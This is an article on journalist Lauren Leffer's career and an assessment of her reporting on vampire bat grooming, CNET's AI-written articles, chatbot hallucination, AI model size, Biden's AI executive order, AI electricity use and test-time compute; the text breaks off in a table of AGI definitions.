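# Lauren Leffer: career and reporting of a science and technology journalist

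## From biology research to the Gizmodo newsroom

Lauren Leffer is an American journalist who writes about science, technology and the environment. She trained as a biologist before taking a master's degree at New York University and reporting breaking news for the technology site Gizmodo. She then held a tech reporting fellowship at Scientific American, where she is now a contributing writer, a freelancer who writes for the magazine regularly. According to her Science News biography, she is based in Baltimore and covers "artificial intelligence, climate and weird biology".

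### The vampire bat study

In October 2015, the journal PLOS ONE published a paper Leffer wrote as an undergraduate at the University of Maryland with Gerald Carter, a biologist there who studied how vampire bats share food. *Social Grooming in Bats* (Carter and Leffer, 2015) examined whether vampire bats are unusual among bats in how much they groom one another, which they do by licking or chewing at another bat's body to clean it.

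The question matters because vampire bats share food. They live on blood, nearly a fifth of them fail to feed on a given night, and a bat can starve in under 72 hours. Bats that have fed sometimes regurgitate blood for those that have not, and no other bats share food this way. Among primates, grooming helps maintain relationships that later bring food, tolerance or support in a fight. If grooming also helps vampire bats maintain such relationships, they should do a lot of it.

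Earlier fieldwork suggested that vampire bats groom each other more than other bats do. Wild vampire bats spend about 5% of their roosting time grooming others, more than Bechstein's bat, an insect-eating species that also forms long-term associations. But vampire bats carry many parasitic flies, so they might simply need more cleaning. Researchers have also watched the social lives of vampire bats much more closely than those of other bats, and may have missed grooming in other species.

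Carter and Leffer avoided both problems by using a captive collection in Michigan, run by the Organization for Bat Conservation. Five species lived there under the same lighting and at the same temperature, with no insect parasites. An observer counted bats from left to right up to a random number, then watched that bat for ten minutes, noting every ten seconds whether it was grooming another bat, grooming itself, feeding or fighting. Each session produced 60 observations, and each species had 13 sessions per sex, for a total of 1,560 observations per species. If the bat was asleep, the observer moved on to the next one, so the results are shares of waking time.

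| Species | Waking time spent grooming others | Sightings this implies, out of 1,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Common vampire bat | 3.65% | 57 |
| Jamaican fruit bat | 0.51% | 8 |
| Straw-coloured fruit bat | 0.26% | 4 |
| Seba's short-tailed bat | 0.13% | 2 |
| Egyptian fruit bat | 0.13% | 2 |

The headline result, that vampire bats groom each other 14 times as much, compares the first row with the average of the other four. It rests on only 16 sightings of grooming across those four species. Against the Jamaican fruit bat alone, the ratio is about seven, and that comparison barely passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.045, corrected for multiple comparisons). The other three comparisons passed it easily. The vampire bats' own figure is also uncertain, with a range of about 1.5% to 6.3%. The evidence that vampire bats groom each other much more than these other bats is therefore considerably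 stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 14.

Carter and Leffer also ruled out some simpler explanations. Vampire bats did not groom *themselves* significantly more than the other species did, so they do not just groom more in general. Differences in feeding, aggression and observer did not explain the gap either. The effect of housing is harder to rule out. The vampire bats had their own cage, a third the volume of the others, where both sexes lived together, while the other four species shared two larger cages divided mostly by sex. No statistical test could separate the effect of the cage from the effect of species, although the 5% figure from the wild makes it unlikely that the cage accounts for much.

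Carter and Leffer went further and argued that the grooming is an adaptation to a cooperative life. They reasoned that a bat gives up little by grooming another, so two bats can build up trust this way before either risks giving away a meal. They cited earlier observations that unfamiliar vampire bats put together in captivity began grooming one another within weeks but did not yet share food. The 2015 study did not measure food sharing, and the evidence linking the two behaviours was correlational. When Carter announced the paper on his blog, he answered the question in its title with "The answer, I think, is yes", and that level of confidence seems about right for the evidence.

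### From field biology to journalism school

Leffer left bat research. Hakai Magazine's *Lauren Leffer* page lists her earlier jobs as research entomologist, park naturalist and curriculum writer, and Inverse's *Lauren Leffer* page, which dates from her time at Gizmodo, calls her "a former bug scientist". Scienceline's *Lauren Leffer* page, the earliest of these biographies, adds laboratory manager, science and technology educator and "surrogate opossum parent". None of the pages gives an employer or a year for these jobs, so her work between the bat paper and graduate school is known only in outline.

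New York University's *Alumni* page lists Leffer among the twelve members of the 2020–21 class of the Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program (SHERP), the university's 16-month graduate journalism course. Students take classes, do internships and write for Scienceline, the program's student magazine.

Scienceline lists ten stories by Leffer, published from November 19, 2020 to June 30, 2021. Several fit her background as a former entomologist and naturalist, covering crows in the city, the future of the Brood X cicadas that emerge every 17 years, and the value of Indigenous knowledge for saving plants. She also wrote about whether people might come to create new species instead of finding them, and about the barriers to change in farming. In ten days of February 2021, she published three health stories. The first two covered changes in access to abortion and how hospital staff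 had adapted to successive waves of the COVID-19 pandemic. The third, on how masks hide other people's emotions, included a quiz that let readers test themselves on masked faces.

The story of November 25, 2020 criticized the Air Quality Index, the US government's colour-coded scale for reporting air pollution. Millions of people rely on the index, but experts "say it's a rough measure at best", according to Scienceline's summary. One possible reason is that the index converts the readings for several pollutants, such as ozone and fine particles, into scores on a common scale, then reports only the highest score. A day on which two pollutants are high can therefore get the same number as a day on which only one is. That difference might matter to someone with asthma who is deciding whether to go for a run.

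The last of the ten, on June 30, 2021, was about drones that spray pesticide. The United States was relaxing its rules on them. As in the air quality story, Leffer attributed the judgment to experts, some of whom believed that the drones' precision might reduce the total amount of chemicals used. Drones save pesticide if farmers use them to treat a few infested patches instead of a whole field, but farmers could end up spraying more often if drones mainly make it cheaper and easier.

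By the time that story came out, she was also writing for national magazines. NYU's *Story Gallery* lists a June 3, 2021, Popular Science piece on native bees in city gardens and a July 16 National Geographic piece on bats developing immunity to white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease that has killed huge numbers of bats. She also interned at Popular Science sometime before spring 2022, and wrote for Audubon Magazine on birds, climate and conservation.

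### Breaking news at Gizmodo

Gizmodo hired Leffer as a breaking news reporter in the spring of 2022. Ahmed (2022), in *Leffer joins Gizmodo as breaking news reporter*, announced the move on April 13 and noted her experience in fact checking, editing, audio and video. A breaking news reporter writes quickly about new events, often starting from another outlet's scoop, then adding context and calling or emailing the people involved. According to Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows journalists' moves, Leffer covered technology, science and the environment at Gizmodo, and also proposed and wrote longer environmental pieces.

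Artificial intelligence became a large part of technology news during her first year in the job. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Within weeks, news broke that the technology site CNET had been publishing machine-written articles. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* appeared on January 17, 2023, nine months after Leffer's hiring. It is unconfirmed whether Leffer wrote it, so its opinions should be attributed to Gizmodo rather than to her, but it gives a good idea of how the newsroom handled AI.

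Another site, Futurism, broke the story. On January 11, its reporter Frank Landymore revealed that CNET had been using an "AI engine" since November 2022 to write basic guides to personal finance, as the media news tracker Mediagazer recorded at the time. The articles carried the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to open the byline's description to learn that no person had written them. CNET's editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, defended the project, promised clearer labels and said that an editor had checked every article. Futurism then read an explainer on compound interest that Guglielmo had held up as an example and found what it called "boneheaded errors", according to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

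Gizmodo listed five errors from CNET's own correction to its article "What Is Compound Interest?" The article implied that $10,000 in a savings account earning 3% a year would earn $10,300 in interest after one year, when it would earn $300. A second example repeated the mistake. The article also said that one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, compound only once a year, when in fact this varies. It got the payments on a five-year car loan wrong. It also confused two standard ways of quoting an interest rate, APR and APY, only the second of which includes the effect of compounding, and gave bad advice as a result.

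Gizmodo added few new facts. It counted 78 AI-written articles, as many as 12 in a single day, and noticed that nearly all now carried a note saying that CNET was reviewing them. It asked CNET whether the same editors, different ones, or another machine would do the reviewing. A spokesperson did not answer that question, but said CNET was checking all the articles and would correct any errors it found.

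An editor can usually assume that a colleague who wrote a draft tried to get the facts right. Gizmodo argued that a generated draft offers no such assurance: "with AI, there is no intent, only the product". The editor has to doubt every phrase across a high volume of text that all sounds authoritative, and Gizmodo concluded that the editors' "failure seems inevitable". It also said that CNET had built the articles to rank high in Google searches and so earn money from advertisements, and acknowledged that Gizmodo relied on advertising too.

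Gizmodo's tone was mocking. The line under the headline began with "Big surprise" and went on to say "CNET's writing robot doesn't know what it's talking about". Other outlets were also critical. Futurism called CNET's AI "kind of a moron", as quoted by Mediagazer, and The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023) called the affair a "journalistic disaster" in its headline.

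The Gizmodo story opens with ChatGPT's tendency to make errors, although CNET said it had designed its tool itself. The blogger Stephen Downes quoted the story at the time in *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles*, and his quotation describes CNET's posts as "generated by ChatGPT". On Gizmodo's own page, the same sentence reads "generated by an artificial intelligence program". Either Downes misquoted the sentence or Gizmodo changed it after publication. The story's update note mentions only the added comment from CNET.

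Gizmodo had written that the failures were "almost certainly" not limited to one article, and eight days later CNET's own review confirmed this. Roush (2023), in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*, cited a report by the news site The Verge that CNET had corrected 41 of 77 articles, one fewer than Gizmodo's total. According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, Guglielmo described only a "small number" of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed incomplete company names or vague wording. In some articles CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", which had been missed because the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed to catch them. Futurism had already found a CNET piece on overdraft fees that closely tracked an earlier one from Forbes Advisor.

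This only partly supports the claim that failure was inevitable. The misused plagiarism checker fits Gizmodo's argument well, since it was a human check that failed. But 36 of the 77 articles needed no correction, and most of the corrections to the rest were small, if one accepts CNET's grading of its own mistakes. The 41 corrected articles show that CNET's checking was poor, but not how much worse the tool was than the staff, without knowing how many of CNET's human-written explainers would have passed the same review.

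CNET paused the tool and said it would resume using it once it trusted the process. It later adopted a formal AI policy. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* reported that, under this policy, CNET was exploring AI for analysing data, making outlines and producing explanatory text. The 77 articles had made up only about 1% of what CNET published in those months, but they did disproportionate damage to its reputation. Wikipedia's editors later classed CNET's output from November 2022 onward as generally unreliable, partly because of worries about advertisers' influence, according to TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*. Gizmodo's owner, G/O Media, nevertheless put AI-generated articles on its own sites later in 2023, including a chronological list of the Star Wars films that had the order wrong. Its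 journalists objected, as The Decoder's *Gizmodo's writers push back against AI-generated articles* recounted.

Leffer left Gizmodo before her fellowship at Scientific American began. Talking Biz News reported her departure in an undated notice that gave no reason. It quoted a tweet in which she mentioned "a…challenging environment", praised the "really wonderful people" still there, and promised bylines elsewhere soon.

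## Reporting on AI at Scientific American

Leffer's next regular job was as a tech reporting fellow, a fixed-term post, at Scientific American. The magazine's author pages list her as a "former tech reporting fellow" without giving dates. One of her earliest stories there is about LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that other laboratories discredited in August 2023, so she had probably started by about then. The pages list 42 items from before April 5, 2024, more than one a week, and only nine from after that date, so the fellowship probably ended sometime in 2024.

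Judging by their headlines, 27 of the 52 items are about AI. A few subjects appear twice, apparently as an article and a podcast episode, so the 27 items cover about two dozen subjects. Several are about reliability, including one on how models such as GPT-4 can get worse with more training. Leffer also wrote about companies training models on people's personal data, and about research suggesting that people absorb an algorithm's bias and keep it after they stop using the algorithm. A story on audio deepfakes started from an alleged recording of racist remarks. Two items covered Nightshade and Glaze, programs that artists use to alter their digital images so that AI models cannot easily learn from them.

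Many of the headlines and summaries mention a new technology's limits. Watermarking is "no quick fix", the artists' tools are "no forever fix", and AI weather forecasting "Can't Replace Humans—Yet". Editors often write headlines, so this caution may be the magazine's as much as Leffer's. Her stories on hallucination, model size and President Biden's executive order made claims specific enough to check against later events.

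### Why chatbots make things up

Scientific American published Leffer's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* on April 5, 2024. A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Leffer opened with a New York law firm that a federal judge had fined $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent court cases. She also mentioned AI-written articles with wrong financial advice, the kind of mistake CNET had made a year earlier.

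Her sources traced the problem to the way language models predict text. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that models always produce an answer, even on topics missing from their training data. Amr Awadallah, head of the AI company Vectara, said that a model trains on far more text than it can store, so it keeps a compressed version and fills the gaps with made-up information. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Leffer that "there's no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated".

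Leffer also reported on a mathematical proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore that hallucination is inevitable. They use a method called diagonalization, in which they number all possible language models and all possible questions. They then define the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, even though a computer could in principle work out all the right answers.

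Kambhampati thought the proof was correct but too broad to explain much, since chatbots also hallucinate on simple requests. Leffer did not mention another problem, which is that the proof counts anything other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It shows that no model can know everything, a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods.

The other theoretical result in the story is closer to what chatbots do. Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology and a coauthor had argued that any calibrated language model will hallucinate. Leffer described calibration as a process of adjusting a model to favour certain outputs, and the magazine corrected an example she had given of it. In Vempala's work, calibration is a property of a model whose probabilities match how often things occur in its training data. If a stranger's birthday appears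 only once in that data, a calibrated model may learn what a birthday looks like without learning which date is right. It then assigns probability to many plausible dates, most of them false.

Kambhampati proposed pairing models with verifiers, either people or other programs, as a remedy. Hakkani-Tür was working on systems that draw on relatively reliable sources, such as medical literature. Awadallah's company was developing a hallucination detector and a news chatbot, AskNews, that looks up recent articles before answering. The only evidence Leffer gave that AskNews was much more accurate than a model alone was the word of Awadallah, who was selling it.

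Leffer ended with her own prediction that specialized tools with built-in checking would partly replace all-purpose chatbots, which would still be useful for ideas and entertainment but would be "not oracles or encyclopedias". Companies did start having AI look up information, but mostly by adding web search to all-purpose chatbots.

The headline's "never" is harder to judge. Many researchers still agreed with it a year later, and Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that some thought the problem would never be fully fixed. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, noted that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than its earlier models. The article still forecast that hallucination would persist as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text.

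OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Vempala coauthored, made a more useful distinction. Some errors are unavoidable if a model has to answer every question, but a model can decline to answer. The paper attributes much of the remaining problem to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%. A model trained with that kind of grading should learn to decline to answer when it is less than 75% sure.

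Some news coverage missed this distinction. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, Computerworld said OpenAI's research had identified three factors that make hallucinations inevitable: facts that are rare in the training data, tasks beyond a model's capacity, and problems too hard for any computer. These factors explain why a model may not know an answer, but they don't force it to make one up.

Test results from autumn 2026 show how much models differ in this respect. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed instead of declining when it could not answer correctly.

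| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not mean that 59% of what it says is false. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The rates are also not comparable with the 3 to 5 percent that Leffer gave for the best models on Vectara's leaderboard, which tests how faithfully models summarize a document.

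No model in the table scored zero, so the headline has not been proved wrong. But Hakkani-Tür's point that models always produce an answer no longer holds for all of them. A strong model can also have a low hallucination rate, as Gemini 4 Carbon did when it came out at the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Better models do not necessarily guess less, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra in that ranking while guessing more often. Much seems to depend on what developers reward, so hallucination looks less like a fixed property of language models than Leffer's headline suggested.

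### Whether AI models need to be big

Leffer's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn't Always Better* dates from November 2023, judging by the events it mentions. It is about the number of parameters in a model, which are the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Training changes them little by little until the model's predictions improve. The models behind the main chatbots had well over 100 billion parameters.

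Leffer's main example of a small model was Microsoft's phi-1.5, which had 1.3 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It performed about as well on standard tests as models five to ten times its size. Microsoft had just announced phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. Leffer wrote that the largest models remained more capable. Ronen Eldan, one of phi-1.5's developers, told her that comparing it with GPT-4 was like comparing a middle school student with an undergraduate.

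The story barely explains how a model so small could do so well. Microsoft's technical report on phi-1.5 attributes much of its performance to training on "textbook quality" text, much of it generated by larger language models. This complicates the case for small models, because phi-1.5 depended on the large models it was meant to be an alternative to. Distillation, which Communications of the ACM describes as transferring knowledge from a large model to a smaller one, also depends on large models.

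Leffer described several drawbacks of large models. They use a lot of electricity, a subject she had covered in a separate story. Only a handful of companies can afford to build them, whereas small models "can in some sense democratize AI", according to Eva Portelance of the Mila-Quebec AI Institute. Most large models do not fit on a phone, so users have to send their data to a company's servers. They are also harder to understand. "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters," said Brenden Lake of New York University, who also warned that training ever larger models on ever more data brings diminishing returns.

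Three years later, Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave figures on how well the company's models predict text. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and credited rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power involved and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not only more computing power, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish still called computing power an important foundation of AI research.

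This broadly supports Leffer's story, but it concerns computing power, not model size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and so does a model a tenth the size trained on ten times as much text. Kaplan's figure therefore does not show whether Claude models have shrunk, and Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts.

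Models that improved after their initial training on text are better evidence that bigger is not always better. Radar Digital gives some of Kaplan's figures. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measure prediction on different texts and the models' capabilities were tested under different conditions.

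The best models may still be exceptionally large. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic had said only that *most* of its 2026 models were below 10²⁶ operations. Its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above that. The diminishing returns Lake described are therefore compatible with companies continuing to spend more on their top models.

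Cheaper models catch up quickly with older expensive ones. Artificial Analysis found that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Progress toward democratizing AI has been weaker among the most capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download now or soon, trailed the leading closed model by 12 points on its revised index, compared with three previously. Portelance's argument still applies to researchers who do not need the most capable model, the group she mainly had in mind.

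### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Leffer's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say, but Not Enough* came out the same week. The headline sums up what her sources told her. The order was nearly 20,000 words long, and most of it created committees, called for reports or directed federal agencies to write guidelines. A few sections imposed duties on companies.

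The most important of these required developers of large new models to share safety test results and training information with the government before release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The order also called for federal standards and for "red-teaming", in which friendly hackers look for a system's weaknesses before hostile ones do. The Department of Commerce had eight months to identify good ways to label AI-generated content.

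Leffer wrote that the reporting duty covered models with "tens of billions of parameters" that could threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That was part of the order's definition, but she left out the computing threshold, which mattered more in practice. Until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria, companies generally had to report only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model could have hundreds of billions of parameters and still fall below that threshold.

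Her sources liked the order's scope. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it "really, really big" and expected the information it gathered to lay the groundwork for regulation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought it would influence companies it did not directly cover. The government buys a lot of technology, and a company that has to meet a standard for one large customer will often apply it to all its customers.

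They also found gaps. Rudin noted that the order did not specifically protect biometric data such as face scans. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms, and Jennifer King of Stanford University worried about military use and surveillance. Daniel Ho, also at Stanford, doubted that the government could carry out all of the order. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for the government, and Ho had found that agencies verifiably carried out less than half of what earlier AI orders required. He added that no robust method existed for the watermarks that the Department of Commerce was supposed to recommend.

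Henshall's (2023) *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* similarly reported in TIME that week that experts still had questions about how the order would work in practice. The agencies seem to have done better than Ho feared. In October 2024, the White House said they had completed more than a hundred required actions on schedule, though this was the administration's assessment of its own work.

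Leffer also warned in the story that executive orders "can be easily reversed", and both Ho and King told her that Congress needed to pass laws. Congress did not make the reporting requirement law, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

After Biden's order ended, California used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI. Anthropic had supported that law, but McCandlish now says the threshold can miss powerful models, according to IT之家. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would not have had to be reported under Biden's order. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

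## Freelance reporting on AI's energy use and on general intelligence

Since the fellowship, Leffer has freelanced for Scientific American, Science News, Audubon and Inverse. Her author biographies are unreliable for these years because some are out of date. Her Inverse biography still lists her at Gizmodo, though the twenty stories below it include one about a temperature record set in 2024. Popular Science and Hakai Magazine still give her location as Brooklyn.

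The newest story on Leffer's Scientific American page, about giving chatbots more computing time, is from early 2025. Her Science News article on general intelligence came out on March 11, 2025, according to Science Buddies' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), and a story on AI that helps decode proteins followed. The latest dated byline on any of her author pages is for a story on Arizona's groundwater, which Audubon published on May 20, 2025.

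### How much electricity AI uses

Leffer began writing about AI's electricity use during the fellowship. Her October 2023 Scientific American article, *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, consists of a short introduction and an interview with Alex de Vries, a doctoral student in Amsterdam already known for his work on cryptocurrency's energy use. The estimate in the story came from a commentary de Vries had published online on October 10 in the energy journal Joule.

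De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, started from a forecast that the chip company Nvidia could ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. Each server drew 6.5 to 10.2 kilowatts, depending on the model, so together they would draw 9.75 to 15.3 gigawatts. Running nonstop for a year, they would use 85.4 to 134 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

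Leffer gave only the lower figure, writing that the servers would use "at least" 85.4 TWh if they ran at full capacity. That is accurate, but she left out de Vries's warning that they probably would not. The interview does mention that the estimate omits cooling, which de Vries told her adds about 10% at Google and 50% at an average data center. These two corrections could cancel out, since servers running at two-thirds of capacity in an average data center would use the original amount. The estimate also covers only one year's shipments from one company, so it is not a forecast for AI as a whole.

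De Vries also told Leffer that if every Google search became a chatbot conversation, Google would need as much electricity as Ireland, about 29 TWh a year. He added that this would not happen, because the servers would cost $100 billion and nobody could supply them quickly enough. He used the example to ask, "Do we really need to be using this technology in the first place?"

Leffer returned to that question in two stories in late 2024. Audubon's *How the AI Boom Threatens to Short-Circuit Climate Action*, published on December 10, is mostly about data centers' existing effects on the power supply. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, had 8.8 million square feet of data centers in 2016, which more than doubled by 2020 and then doubled again. The county's power demand rose 340% between 2018 and 2023. To meet that demand, the regional grid operator planned to keep running coal plants in West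 Virginia and Maryland that had been due to close, and Dominion Energy was building a gas plant 100 miles to the south.

This is firmer evidence than a forecast of server sales, although it does not separate AI from data centers' other uses. Leffer called AI "one major reason" for the boom in a county that had hosted data centers for decades. For the whole country, she again relied on a projection, this time from Bloomberg, that data centers could go from about 4.5% of US energy demand in 2022 to 17% in 2030. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told her that US renewable energy production had grown by only about 1% a year since 2010, and that this rate would have to more than double to offset the worst-case forecasts for data centers alone.

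Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* weighs these costs against the benefits. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory cited an analysis in which skilled workers performed 40% better with AI tools. David Patterson, an engineer at Google, argued that it was too early to know whether the technology would be worth the investment. Chien replied, in effect, that nobody should count on that. Efficiency gains had offset the growth of computing for decades, but by the end of 2020 data centers were expanding faster than efficiency was improving.

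Leffer's own views are much easier to find in these two stories than in the interview. In Science News, she suggested that perhaps not everyone should be able to make voice clones and photorealistic images with a click, and asked whether a "generative meme machine" deserves the same resources as a hurricane forecasting model. In Audubon, she wrote that businesses would "need external prodding" to become sustainable, and listed tax breaks, more oversight and outright restrictions as options. Her sources favoured regulation too, but she made the argument in her own voice. Format explains part of the difference, because an interview leaves a reporter little room for opinions. She had already called AI "the latest tech fad" in 2023.

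The weakest numbers in the 2024 stories are those for single requests. Science News gave the International Energy Agency's estimate that a ChatGPT query uses about ten times as much energy as a standard search, which would be around 3 watt-hours. It also said that composing an email with a chatbot can take seven times as much energy as charging an iPhone 16, and Audubon compared an email to driving a two-ton electric car half a mile. A phone battery holds roughly 14 watt-hours and an electric car uses around 300 per mile, so these comparisons imply 100 to 150 watt-hours per email. It is hard to see why an email would need over thirty times as much energy as an ordinary query.

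Companies later published much lower figures. The reporter Casey Crownhart told Science Friday that Google put its average Gemini query at 0.24 watt-hours and OpenAI put ChatGPT's at 0.34. The email comparisons now look badly misleading, although these figures are the companies' own averages and models had become more efficient in the meantime. Patterson had told Leffer that he did not understand the science behind such estimates and that only close cooperation with a company like Google could produce an accurate one. Leffer reported this objection and the researchers' reply that companies released too little data for better estimates.

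Science News also reported that ChatGPT handled 13 million queries a day, compared with 8.5 billion Google searches. De Vries's commentary had used a figure of 195 million queries, exactly fifteen times as many, so the 13 million may have been a count of users. If ChatGPT handled 195 million queries a day, Google search would still have used more energy in total, but four to five times as much instead of more than sixty times.

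Total electricity use has kept rising even though single queries now use less electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, put the consumption of the world's data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 rounded the projection up to 1,000 TWh. These figures do not show that de Vries was wrong by a factor of five or more.

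| | De Vries, 2023 | International Energy Agency, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | One year's shipments of Nvidia AI servers | All data centers, whether or not they run AI |
| Type of figure | Calculation for 2027, at full capacity | Estimate for 2025, projection for 2030 |
| Cooling | Left out | Included |
| Electricity per year | 85.4–134 TWh | 485 TWh, rising to 950–1,000 TWh |

The search example has held up less well than the server estimate. According to the IEA, answering all the world's conventional searches with simple AI text queries would now take less than 4 TWh a year, far below the 29 TWh de Vries calculated for Google alone. But the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centers still grew by 50% in 2025. De Vries had predicted this in the interview, arguing that efficiency increases demand and so does not save energy in the end. De Vries, who now publishes as de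 Vries-Gao, has since looked for a better way to measure the total. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) used the manufacturer TSMC's capacity to package AI chips.

### More computing time for each answer

Demand keeps growing partly because some AI models now use much more computing per question. Leffer explained this technique, called test-time compute, in Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*. The term refers to computing used while a model works out an answer, rather than during training. As in her earlier story on model size, she reported that building ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns, and she presented test-time compute as an alternative.

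The simplest version is to ask a chatbot the same question many times. If each try has an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten answers is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, so many systems use a "verifier", a program that grades the model's outputs. For computer code, the verifier can run the code to see whether it works. Other verifiers check each step of a longer solution, or send errors back to the model to correct.

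Amanda Bertsch, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Leffer that the technique helps most where there is an objectively right answer, as in code and mathematics. It helps less with poems or translations, which are hard to rank. Leffer compared the technique to making an exam open-book. The comparison fits a verifier that runs code, since running the code produces new information, but it fits less well when a model just writes out its intermediate steps, which is closer to giving a student scratch paper and more time.

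The specific figures for accuracy gains came from OpenAI, which said its o1 model was up to eight times more accurate than its predecessors on programming competition prompts and nearly 40% more accurate on PhD-level science questions. A spokesperson said the then-unreleased o3 was nearly three times as accurate as o1 on certain reasoning questions. But one method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raised the response time from about five seconds to five minutes. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, whom Leffer had also interviewed about hallucination, said such a delay would make it useless for a voice assistant, but that the technique might save energy overall if it let developers use smaller models or train fewer of them. Leffer closed by advising developers to "think long and hard" before making their models do the same.

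The approach became standard anyway. Leffer gave only one sentence to training models with the same methods they later use to answer questions, but Kaplan's figures suggest that this kind of training has been central to recent progress. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen sharply. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025, around when Leffer's story appeared, to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Her concern about energy has held up better than her concern about price, because people now use these models for much bigger jobs. The IEA found that reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation.

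### What counts as general intelligence

Some of Leffer's sources thought test-time compute could bring AI closer to humanlike intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work, and Leffer wrote two articles about the dispute. The first, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, came out in Scientific American in mid-2024 and compared several standards for AGI.

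| Whose standard | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky, computer scientist, in 1970 | Read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight |
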